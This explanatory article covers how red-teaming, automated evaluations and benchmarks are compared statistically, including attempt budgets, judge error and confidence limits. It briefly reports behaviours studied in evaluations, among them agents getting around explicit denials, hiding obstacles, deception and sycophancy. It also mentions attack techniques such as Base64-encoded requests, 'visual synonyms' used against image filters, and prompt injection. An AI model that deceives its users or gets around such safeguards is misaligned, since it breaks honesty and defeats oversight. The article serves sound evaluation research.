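# Agreement between red-teaming, automated evaluations and benchmarks in finding AI model failures

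## What it means for two tests to find the same failure

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models for failures before and after release. A failure is behaviour that the developer or evaluator has defined as unwanted, such as helping with a crime or taking an action nobody authorised. Most of this testing takes one of three forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule that evaluators apply to many models. An automated evaluation is a test that software runs and scores. Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures in which people, programs or both choose what to try next based on what the model just did. A finding is a reported failure, together with the inputs and conditions under which it appeared.

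These methods often give different results for the same model. A chatbot may refuse nearly every harmful request on a benchmark but answer one when a tester keeps trying. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a common pattern in which many defences look robust under static test suites but do much worse once the attacker adapts or spreads the attack over several turns of conversation. Both results may well be correct, because the benchmark measured the share of requests on one particular list that the model answered, while the tester showed that there is at least one way past the refusals. Anyone comparing two tests therefore has to specify what they should agree about before judging whether they do.

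### Fixed or adaptive, human or machine

Two distinctions describe how the methods differ better than their names do. One is whether the inputs stay fixed or change in response to the model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that the tools for running tests fall on a spectrum. At one end are benchmark-style tools such as Nvidia's Garak, which come with a ready-made set of prompts. They are convenient and can run many tests at once, and some calculate an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the attacker met. But a static set of prompts may miss what a model does over a long exchange. It also lacks new attacks until a developer adds them, and for many of these tools nobody is doing so. At the other end are evaluation harnesses such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, which provide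 the software for running tests but require testers to supply their own data and code.

The other distinction is whether a human or a machine does each job in a test. There are at least two jobs, writing the inputs and judging whether each response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Different parties can do the two jobs, so "human red-teaming" may well mean that people write the attacks and a machine judges the responses. CSET found that more than half of the tools it assessed included AI judges, that none explicitly provided for human scoring, and that the documentation didn't discuss how reliable the AI judges were.

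Automated red-teaming counts as red-teaming because an AI attacker adapts, using each answer to write a better prompt, and it is also an automated evaluation because software runs and scores the whole process. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such approaches "blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking". *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this mixture as an advantage. The paper says that manual red-teaming can uncover valuable failures but explores a small, hard-to-reproduce share of the possible prompts, while fixed benchmarks allow comparison but may miss failures peculiar to one model. It proposes an adaptive search with a fixed query budget and explicit requirements for diversity and coverage, so that two models face the same amount of effort even though the prompts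 differ.

Benchmarks complicate the labels further, because a benchmark scored by software is also an automated evaluation. A headline that "automated evaluation and red-teaming disagree" might therefore be based on comparing a prompt list with a human attacker, or an AI attacker with a human one. These are different experiments, and a gap in one is weak evidence of a gap in the other.

Adaptive search also has limits, because every test starts from a threat model, which describes the system, the weaknesses that matter and the circumstances in which they might appear. CSET compares this to a bank testing its vault. A red team given lockpicks and rope tests the doors, while one given personnel files tests the staff, and each learns little about the risk the other is testing. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about automation. On benchmarks such as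 AIRTBench and HarmBench, automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than people do, and find them faster and more cheaply. But each benchmark fixes in advance which harms, attack types and contexts count, so an optimiser searches that set more thoroughly without revealing harms outside it.

The same work notes that the standard benchmarks are in English. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* points to JailBench, a benchmark that exposed safety mechanisms that seem effective in English but fail in Mandarin. An English benchmark and an automated attacker working in English could therefore agree perfectly that a model is safe, only because neither tested it in a language where its safety mechanisms fail.

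### What each approach can answer

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three approaches that the company invests in and considers useful for different measurement questions. They don't quite match the three methods above, since they include watching models in use, but they illustrate why the methods' results may differ.

OpenAI uses the term "static evals" for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or environments with defined scoring criteria. The company often builds one after it has identified a failure, then tracks the result across model generations. Its evaluations for GPT-6.2 include tests of whether agents get around explicit denials, whether models conceal obstacles that stopped them finishing a task, and whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI can use such a test to check whether a known problem has grown or shrunk since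 the last model, but the test is poorly suited to discovering problems nobody has thought of.

Observation during training and deployment covers a wider range of tasks and environments than static evals do. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps, looking for behaviours that emerge or return. This observation is meant to show what a model does on tasks that weren't designed to expose misbehaviour. How closely the results match those of static evals has to be measured, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates the comparison.

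The remaining approach uses AI agents to deliberately provoke misbehaviour. According to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина's summary of the post, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the main limitation is that results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. An adversarial audit can show that a failure is possible, but estimating its frequency requires further assumptions.

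It is unsurprising when an adversarial auditor finds a failure that a static eval did not, because the auditor tries inputs that the fixed tasks don't cover. It is much more surprising when plain, fixed requests produce a failure 5% of the time and the auditor reports nothing. The auditor's search was open-ended, so it could have tried plain requests too, and the likely explanations are its instructions, its effort or its judge.

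OpenAI also says in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the right set-up depends on the claim being tested. A standardised harness may suit a comparison of systems under identical conditions. To show that safeguards hold, evaluators should use the strongest credible attack available to the assumed adversary. An evaluator who follows this advice for both purposes will run two different tests on the same model and should expect the results to differ.

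### How findings become tests

In practice, red-teaming, automated evaluations and benchmarks constantly borrow from each other. When one test has borrowed from another, a failure that appears in both does not count as two independent findings.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how human findings become an automated test. After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI checks which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. Where no policy applies, it decides whether to write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. External red-teamers and OpenAI may differ about what is acceptable, so a red-teamer's finding may not count as a failure. OpenAI then uses the red-teamers' prompts as seeds for an evaluation that it can rerun quickly and cheaply.

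For the image generator DALL-E 3, open-ended red-teaming exposed gaps around misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm imagery. OpenAI took red-teamers' prompts in selected areas and had GPT-4 generate more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten the offending prompts. With GPT-4 itself, red-teamers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, and OpenAI later built evaluations of whether one model could encode a text for another to decode. Similarly, *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes the AI company Anthropic describing red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can be a precursor to automated, quantitative evaluation.

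Developers also build tests from failures seen in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks produced failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new adversarial evaluations from the incidents. OpenAI found that models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in production.

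This borrowing inflates agreement. If a benchmark grew out of a red team's prompts, the two will tend to find the same weaknesses, and their agreement adds little to what the red team alone had shown. But borrowing can also produce disagreement. Ahmad and colleagues recall that red-teamers used "visual synonyms" to get sexually explicit images past an earlier DALL-E system's defences, and that OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. A benchmark made from those prompts would presumably show a low failure rate on the repaired system, while a new red team looking for new failures would report different ones. The two lists might not overlap at all, but that would be because of the order in which the testing and repairs happened, not because either method works badly.

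Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when one of them played no part in shaping the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with benchmark scores as the target. Better scores on those benchmarks might have shown only that the methods were tuned to them. But the strongest methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark and under Petri, an automated audit that holds multi-turn conversations. The fixed and adaptive tests therefore agreed that the retrained model was better than the original, though they could still have disagreed on how often either model failed.

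### Five levels of agreement

In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for "novel" vulnerabilities in its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, pointed out that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known. Even with a complete list, the organisers would have needed a rule for telling a new failure from an old one. For example, if a model writes a scam email on request, and also writes it when the request is encoded in Base64, they would have to decide whether to count one failure or two.

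Whether two tests have found the same failure depends on how narrowly "the same" is defined. Under the narrowest definition, the same prompt under the same conditions produces a failure in both tests. A broader definition requires only the same behaviour, such as writing a letter that impersonates a bank, even if the prompts differ. A still broader one requires only the same category of harm, such as fraud. Tests can also agree in their overall scores, either on how several models rank from safest to least safe or on the rate at which a model fails.

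An invented example shows how much these can differ. An evaluator tests five models, P to T, in four categories of harm: fraud, privacy, weapons and self-harm. The benchmark has 200 fixed requests, and each model gets one try at each request. The red team is an AI attacker that has 50 goals and can try many prompts for each.

| Model | Benchmark requests answered harmfully (of 200) | Red-team goals met (of 50) |
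|---|---|---|
| P | 2 (1%) | 12 (24%) |
| Q | 4 (2%) | 10 (20%) |
| R | 8 (4%) | 20 (40%) |
| S | 12 (6%) | 35 (70%) |
| T | 20 (10%) | 30 (60%) |

For model R, the attacker wrote its own prompts and none of them is in the benchmark, so agreement on inputs is zero. Agreement is partial when the evaluator sorts the failures by behaviour. The 8 benchmark failures show 6 distinct behaviours and the 20 red-team successes show 10, with 4 behaviours on both lists. Agreement is complete when the failures are sorted by category, because every failure on either list belongs to fraud or privacy. The rankings of the five models are close, with P and Q swapped and S and T swapped. The rates for model R are far apart, at 4% and 40%.

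Someone who wanted to report that the two methods agree could cite the categories of failure, someone who wanted to report an alarming disagreement could cite the failure rates, and both reports would be accurate. A statement that two tests "agree" is therefore close to useless unless it specifies what they agree on. Which measure matters depends on how the result will be used. An engineer repairing model R needs the list of behaviours. A company choosing between the five models can use the ranking alone. A regulator with a maximum permitted failure rate needs the rate, and needs to know which of the two rates it has.

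Coarse agreement is also more likely to happen by chance. If there are only four categories and two methods each land on two of them at random, they will pick the same pair one time in six. Exact agreement on inputs is nearly impossible when one method makes up its prompts as it goes, so its absence means very little. The levels of agreement also can't be ranked in a single order. Agreement on an input normally brings agreement on the behaviour and the category, provided the judges agree, but two tests can report the same 4% failure rate for one model and have no behaviour in common.

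### Measuring agreement

Researchers use a different statistic for each kind of comparison. For two lists of findings, a common choice is Jaccard overlap, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For Model R, the benchmark found 6 behaviours, the red team found 10, and 4 were on both lists, so the overlap is 4/(6 + 10 − 4) = 4/12, or 0.33. The figure is sensitive to the length of the lists. If the red team's 10 behaviours had included all 6 of the benchmark's, the overlap would still have been only 0.6. The one-sided shares are often worth reporting too. Here the red team found 4 of the benchmark's 6 behaviours (67%), and the benchmark found 4 of the red team's 10 (40%). None of these numbers include failures that both methods missed, which need a separate estimate.

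Cohen's kappa suits a different situation, in which two judges label the same responses. Suppose that judges A and B each read 100 responses:

| | B says harmful | B says safe |
|---|---|---|
| A says harmful | 10 | 10 |
| A says safe | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, which sounds good. But most of the responses are safe, and two judges who both say "safe" most of the time will agree often without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this:

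κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge A labels 20% of the responses harmful and judge B labels 15% harmful. If they assigned those labels at random, both would choose "harmful" 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time and both would choose "safe" 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time, so chance agreement is 71%. Their observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

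The correction lowers the score most when failures are rare, as they usually are in tests of well-defended models. A judge who called all 100 responses safe would still match judge A on 80 of them, but kappa would be 0. If the original two judges had instead agreed on 40 harmful responses and 45 safe ones, with the same 15 disputes, raw agreement would again be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between sets with very different shares of harmful responses.

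Calculating kappa requires the lower right-hand cell of the table, the number of cases that both judges called safe. Jaccard overlap leaves out that cell, and for these judges it is 10/25, or 0.40. An open-ended red team has no natural count of the failures it looked for and did not find, so researchers comparing lists of findings usually can't calculate kappa.

For rankings the usual measure is Spearman rank correlation. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. When there are no ties, the formula is

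ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In the invented example the benchmark ranks P to T as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the red team ranks them as 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is a high correlation, though from very few models: two unrelated orderings of five models would match at least this well about one time in fifteen.

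Spearman correlation ignores the size of the scores, so comparing rates requires another measure, the simplest being their ratio. For model R, the red team's rate is 40% and the benchmark's is 4%, a ratio of 10. Across the five models, the ratio ranges from 6 for T to 24 for P, so no single factor converts one test's results into the other's, even though the rankings nearly match. A ratio of 10 does not by itself show that the attacker was more skilful, because the attacker also had many attempts at each goal while the benchmark allowed one, and the judges may have made different errors. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly found that published results for different models are difficult to compare because organisations use different attempt budgets, judges and threat models.

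## When two failure rates can be compared

In the invented example, model R failed on 4% of the benchmark's requests and on 40% of the red team's goals. Those figures conflict only if both tests were meant to measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, sets out the conditions for validly comparing attack success rates and argues that published comparisons often don't meet them.

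The paper begins with an analogy from medicine. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. A doctor wants to know about future patients, so the trial's rates serve as estimates of survival in a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. If the researchers had counted two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they enrolled.

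### What a rate estimates

The estimand in a test of an AI model depends on the distribution of goals, the success criteria and the conditions. The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests from which the tester's list is sampled. The success criteria define exactly what counts as a failure. The conditions include the model's settings, the attacker's resources, the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results. Changing any of these changes what the failure rate measures, even if the model stays the same.

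Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. A larger sample reduces the random error in a rate, but it doesn't help meet either requirement. It can't make two-year survival comparable to three-year survival or correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

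Using the same test twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's questions, its score no longer measures the same thing as the old model's score. A comparison can also be fair when the tests differ. For example, an evaluator comparing toxic speech in English and French needs different prompts for each language, but the same definition of toxic speech.

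Test conditions can easily change between two measurements of the same model. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted July results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report released with the model) gave a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 with the same number of attempts. This increase is not evidence that Opus 5 became easier to attack, because the September figures cover nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Gray Swan ran those tests with filters that passed some requests to an older model.

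The same caution applies within a single test. Developers often compare a model's failure rates across categories of harm and conclude, for example, that the model is weaker on fraud than on weapons. But the difference may come from the prompts, unless those in both categories are equally hard to refuse or reflect how often people make such requests in real use.

### One attempt or many

The number of attempts probably causes more confusion than any other condition. Suppose that a request has probability p of producing a failure each time someone sends it, and that the attempts are independent. The model withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p. It withstands two with probability (1 − p)², and K attempts with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one failure in K attempts is therefore

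1 − (1 − p)^K

If the chance of failure on each attempt (p) is 2% and the number of attempts (K) is 50, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A benchmark that sends each request once would find a failure rate of 2%, while a red team that sends each request up to 50 times would find a rate of about 64%. The two results agree, because both follow from the same 2% chance per attempt.

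Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attack methods different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues had tested a new method against an established one on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the established one. For the new method, they sampled 8 responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per request, and used software to pick the most promising one for the judge. For the established method, they took a single response per request. A request with only a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show that the new method is better, though it may well be.

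The Microsoft team also tested how often repetition alone could produce failures. They took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attack methods and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampling 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a failure. In the original study, the unaltered requests had a success rate of 31% with one response each, while the best attack method reached 88% with about 50 tries and most of the others stayed below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, an attack method should at least have to beat unaltered requests that get the same number of tries.

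The same metric name can refer to different measurements. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one version of an attack succeeds, while others use it for the success rate of the single best version. If an attack has two versions and each works on a different half of the goals, its "Top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

### When some requests are harder than others

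The formula applies to a single request, and to a benchmark's average only if every request has the same chance of producing a failure. Suppose instead that 2% of the requests fail every time and the other 98% never do. The benchmark's average failure rate is still 2%, but trying each request 50 times, or even 5,000 times, would also produce failures on only 2% of them.

These two cases are the extremes. Extra attempts can't lower the rate, so it never drops below 2%. They add least for requests that were already likely to fail, so if some requests are more likely to fail than others, the same average gives a rate below 64%. A benchmark average of 2% is therefore compatible with any rate from 2% to 64% over 50 independent attempts at the same requests. If a red team with the same requests, judge and model settings reports 80%, repetition can't explain the gap, so the attacker must have found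 better prompts.

Real results mostly lie between the extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attacks on several leading models using 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Each request followed the formula, and the chance that a model withstood every attempt shrank exponentially. The average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests were so unlikely to succeed on any one attempt that they kept failing for thousands of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attacks eventually succeeded on every request, leaving none to slow the average.

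Anthropic's published figures show the same pattern. The table compares them with the formula's predictions if every goal were equally easy. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures for Gray Swan's benchmark come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and that model's coding figures come from Anthropic's system card. The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 card.

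| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported rate | Rate if all goals were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 67.5% (27 of 40 scenarios) | 99.6% |

The prediction is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100 or 200. The attacker in the coding tests could also adapt, which should have pushed the reported rates above the prediction. They were most likely lower because some scenarios were very hard to break and others fairly easy. The 2.68% and 67.5% figures for Opus 5 come from the same test, but a reader who saw them in separate news stories would probably think two evaluators had disagreed.

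If a model's chance of failing varies across requests, allowing more attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that model A always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of failing on every request. With one attempt per request, B fails half as often as A. With 50 attempts, A still fails on 2% of requests, but B fails at least once on about 39%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal between two attack methods aimed at GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that did worse with one attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

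Chouldechova's team varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature throughout. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it moved others from practically no chance to a small one, which becomes much larger over 49 attempts.

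An evaluator who has recorded several attempts for each request can estimate this unevenness and project the rate to larger numbers of attempts. Feng and colleagues assume that the success chances of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters α and β. For large K the rate is then approximately

1 − c × K^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on both parameters. A small α means that many requests have chances close to zero, and the rate climbs slowly. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

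This kind of projection requires data that most developers don't publish. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had released about prompt injection by mid-2026, and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with the number of attempts. For the other three, outsiders can't tell whether a red team's higher figure reflects a real disagreement or just results from more attempts.

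### Errors in the prompts and the judge

Two tests can have matching estimands and still measure them badly, for example by including requests that aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues' list was supposed to contain requests that violate AI companies' usage policies, but it includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the list's ten political requests and found that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. A high "failure" rate on such a list partly measures how willing a model is to answer harmless questions.

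The other way is through the judge. Let a be the true failure rate. The judge correctly flags some share of the real failures, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the safe responses, the false positive rate (FPR). Real failures make up a share a of all responses and safe ones make up 1 − a, so the expected measured rate is

E(rate) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

This equals a for every model only if the judge is perfect. With an imperfect judge, two equally unsafe systems can get different scores. In the paper's example, systems A and B both fail half of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. Those figures imply the following counts for 1,000 responses from each system:

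| | Real failures flagged (of 500) | Safe responses flagged (of 500) | Total flagged | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 380 | 80 | 460 | 800 |
| System B | 450 | 150 | 600 | 800 |

The judge catches a larger share of system B's failures but also wrongly flags a larger share of B's safe responses, so its accuracy is the same for both systems. Even reporting accuracy separately for each system would not reveal the problem. The paper therefore recommends reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method. Some attacks make models produce strange or garbled text, which judges may mistake for compliance, so even two tests that share a judge can be biased in different directions. Using different judges adds more disagreement, sometimes enough to change which model looks safer.

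When failures are rare, false positives can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. If a model fails 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate will be about 5.9%, and most of the flagged responses will be harmless. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model that faces 50 attempts per goal will appear to fail on about 39% of the goals. A red team that counts the best of many attempts should check its successes by hand, or with a second judge, before it reports any rate.

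A judge can also miss most of the failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges of agents that handle customer transactions and found that a judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate. If a benchmark with such a judge reports 0% and a red team with human judges reports 10%, the two results may not conflict.

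If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the difference disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the error rates from a set of responses that people have also labelled, and how to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of its examples, the judge correctly classifies 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the incorrect ones, and about 200 labelled responses are needed to get the interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

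Measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them to correct another model's score saves money, but it can make the comparison less accurate. With the figures above, applying A's error rates to B gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which widens a false gap of 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case using ordinary biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one AI judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

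### How close is close enough

If two tests share an estimand and have good judges, whether their rates agree depends on how far apart the rates are relative to the random error in each. Suppose one test finds 12 failures in 400 attempts (3%) and another finds 9 in 150 (6%). The effect size, meaning the size of the difference between the rates, can be expressed as a ratio, here 2.

Ratios are easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is approximately

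√(1/12 − 1/400 + 1/9 − 1/150) = 0.43

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of ln 2. Converted back to ratios, it runs from about 0.9 to 4.7, so the second test's true rate could be anywhere from slightly lower than the first's to more than four times as high.

Because this interval includes 1, a conventional significance test finds no significant difference. Researchers sometimes mistakenly report this as agreement, but the data are equally compatible with a fourfold disagreement. Smaller tests are more likely to "agree" in this sense, and two tests of ten prompts each would almost never differ significantly.

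To show agreement, the evaluator has to state how large a difference would be tolerable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. If the margin is a ratio between one half and 2, an interval from 0.9 to 4.7 doesn't show agreement, because it extends beyond 2. It doesn't show disagreement either, because part of it lies inside the margin. The tests, with 12 failures in 400 and 9 in 150, were therefore too small to tell whether the two rates agree.

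Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because almost any result can pass as agreement under a margin chosen afterwards. Here, an evaluator who wanted agreement could accept any difference up to a factor of 5. The right margin depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A factor of 2 may not matter to an engineer who wants to know whether a problem is common or rare, but it could matter a great deal to a regulator with a 4% limit.

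Narrower margins require more prompts. If both tests measure a failure rate of exactly 3%, each needs about 520 prompts for the interval around the ratio of the rates to fit between one half and 2. For an 80% chance of this when the true rates are equal, each test needs about 1,400 prompts. Narrowing the margin to between 0.8 and 1.25 takes roughly 5,000 prompts per test, even if the measured rates match.

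Detecting a real difference between two failure rates takes large samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance is under 19%. Kaur recommends that, before the test begins, evaluators choose the smallest difference they want to be able to detect.

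Two tests can also show different effect sizes for the same improvement solely because they make different numbers of attempts. Suppose a developer halves a model's chance of failure from 4% to 2% per attempt, equally on all requests. A single-attempt benchmark shows the failure rate falling by half. But a red team's chance of finding at least one failure in 50 attempts falls from 87% to 64%, or by only about a quarter.

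### That a failure exists, how often it happens, and that it is absent

Much red-teaming makes no claim about rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it often serves as an "existence proof", producing examples of bad behaviour and exposing problems that nobody had thought to look for. Their criticisms of attack success rates don't apply to such work. If a red team shows that a model will help with a serious crime, it doesn't matter whether that took one attempt or a thousand, so long as the model's response was judged correctly and the attempt stayed within the conditions the evaluator cares about.

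Any method can support the claim that a failure exists, and a benchmark that found nothing doesn't contradict a red team that found a failure. Kaur compares how likely a result is if the model is capable of the failure with how likely it is if the model isn't. If a procedure has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced failure is up to 100 times as likely when the model is capable of it. When the failure is rare, a benchmark is almost equally likely to find nothing whether or not the model is capable of it.

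A claim about how often a failure happens needs a defined population of requests and a count of the trials. Benchmarks provide both, although the rate applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. Automated evaluations can too, if the evaluator fixes how the software generates scenarios and how many attempts it makes. Red-teaming can yield a rate for a particular kind of attacker with a particular budget, if the evaluator counts the trials correctly. Kaur warns that when an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, they count as one trial of the campaign, not a hundred. An independent repeat has to start from scratch.

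The unit matters for benchmarks as well. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful, so we can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

A single failure can show that a problem exists and also lower the estimate of how often it occurs. If a model fails on 1% of requests, a benchmark of 520 requests should produce about five failures, compared with two or three if the rate is 0.5%. Finding exactly one is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. A red team could therefore report that the failure is real, and a benchmark team could report, based on one failure, that it is rarer than feared, without contradicting each other.

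The absence of a failure is the hardest claim to support, and no amount of testing can prove it. Finding zero failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. This drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so after zero failures in 300 trials, the upper limit is about 1% at the 95% confidence level. In general, zero failures in n trials gives a limit of about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

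The limit holds only for independent trials, but many benchmarks contain families of near-identical prompts. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 2%. The limit also covers only failures that the judge would recognise, on requests drawn from the same population. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made this point about a system that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts, which he said gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failed attempts would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but that limit would not apply to a different kind of attacker.

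Even this sort of evidence is too weak for very rare failures. Kaur calculates that when a failure is rarer than about 1 in 70,000, finding no failures on 100,000 independent prompts shifts the odds by less than a factor of 2 towards the true rate being half as high. Making the benchmark bigger isn't a realistic solution at that point.

A failed attack by a good red team can be much stronger evidence than a clean benchmark prompt. Suppose that a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds shift by a factor of 9 towards the model being acceptable. Kaur estimates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure shifts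 the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators therefore learn little from a high attack success rate alone about how reassuring a failed attack is. They also need to know how often the same campaign succeeds against a model known to have the fault and against one known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as the faulty one, but almost none report the results of such tests.

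## What overlap between lists of findings shows

Suppose a human red team reports 40 distinct failures in a model, an automated auditor reports 25, and 10 of them are on both lists. Together they have found 55 (40 + 25 − 10), so the Jaccard overlap is 10/55, or 0.18. Several quite different situations can produce an overlap of 0.18, and each calls for a different response, so the figure doesn't by itself show that one of the methods doesn't work.

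### Why lists differ and why they match

The methods may complement each other. If the human testers focused on long personal conversations and the auditor focused on agents with access to files, each had little chance of finding what the other found, and the developer should keep running both.

Alternatively, both methods may have searched the same areas and each found only a few of the many failures there. If a model has 1,000 equally findable failures and two teams each find 40 at random, they will share 1.6 on average (40 × 40/1,000). Running the human red team a second time helps to tell these two situations apart. If the team's second list overlaps with its first as little as with the auditor's, there is no reason to think that the methods search different areas.

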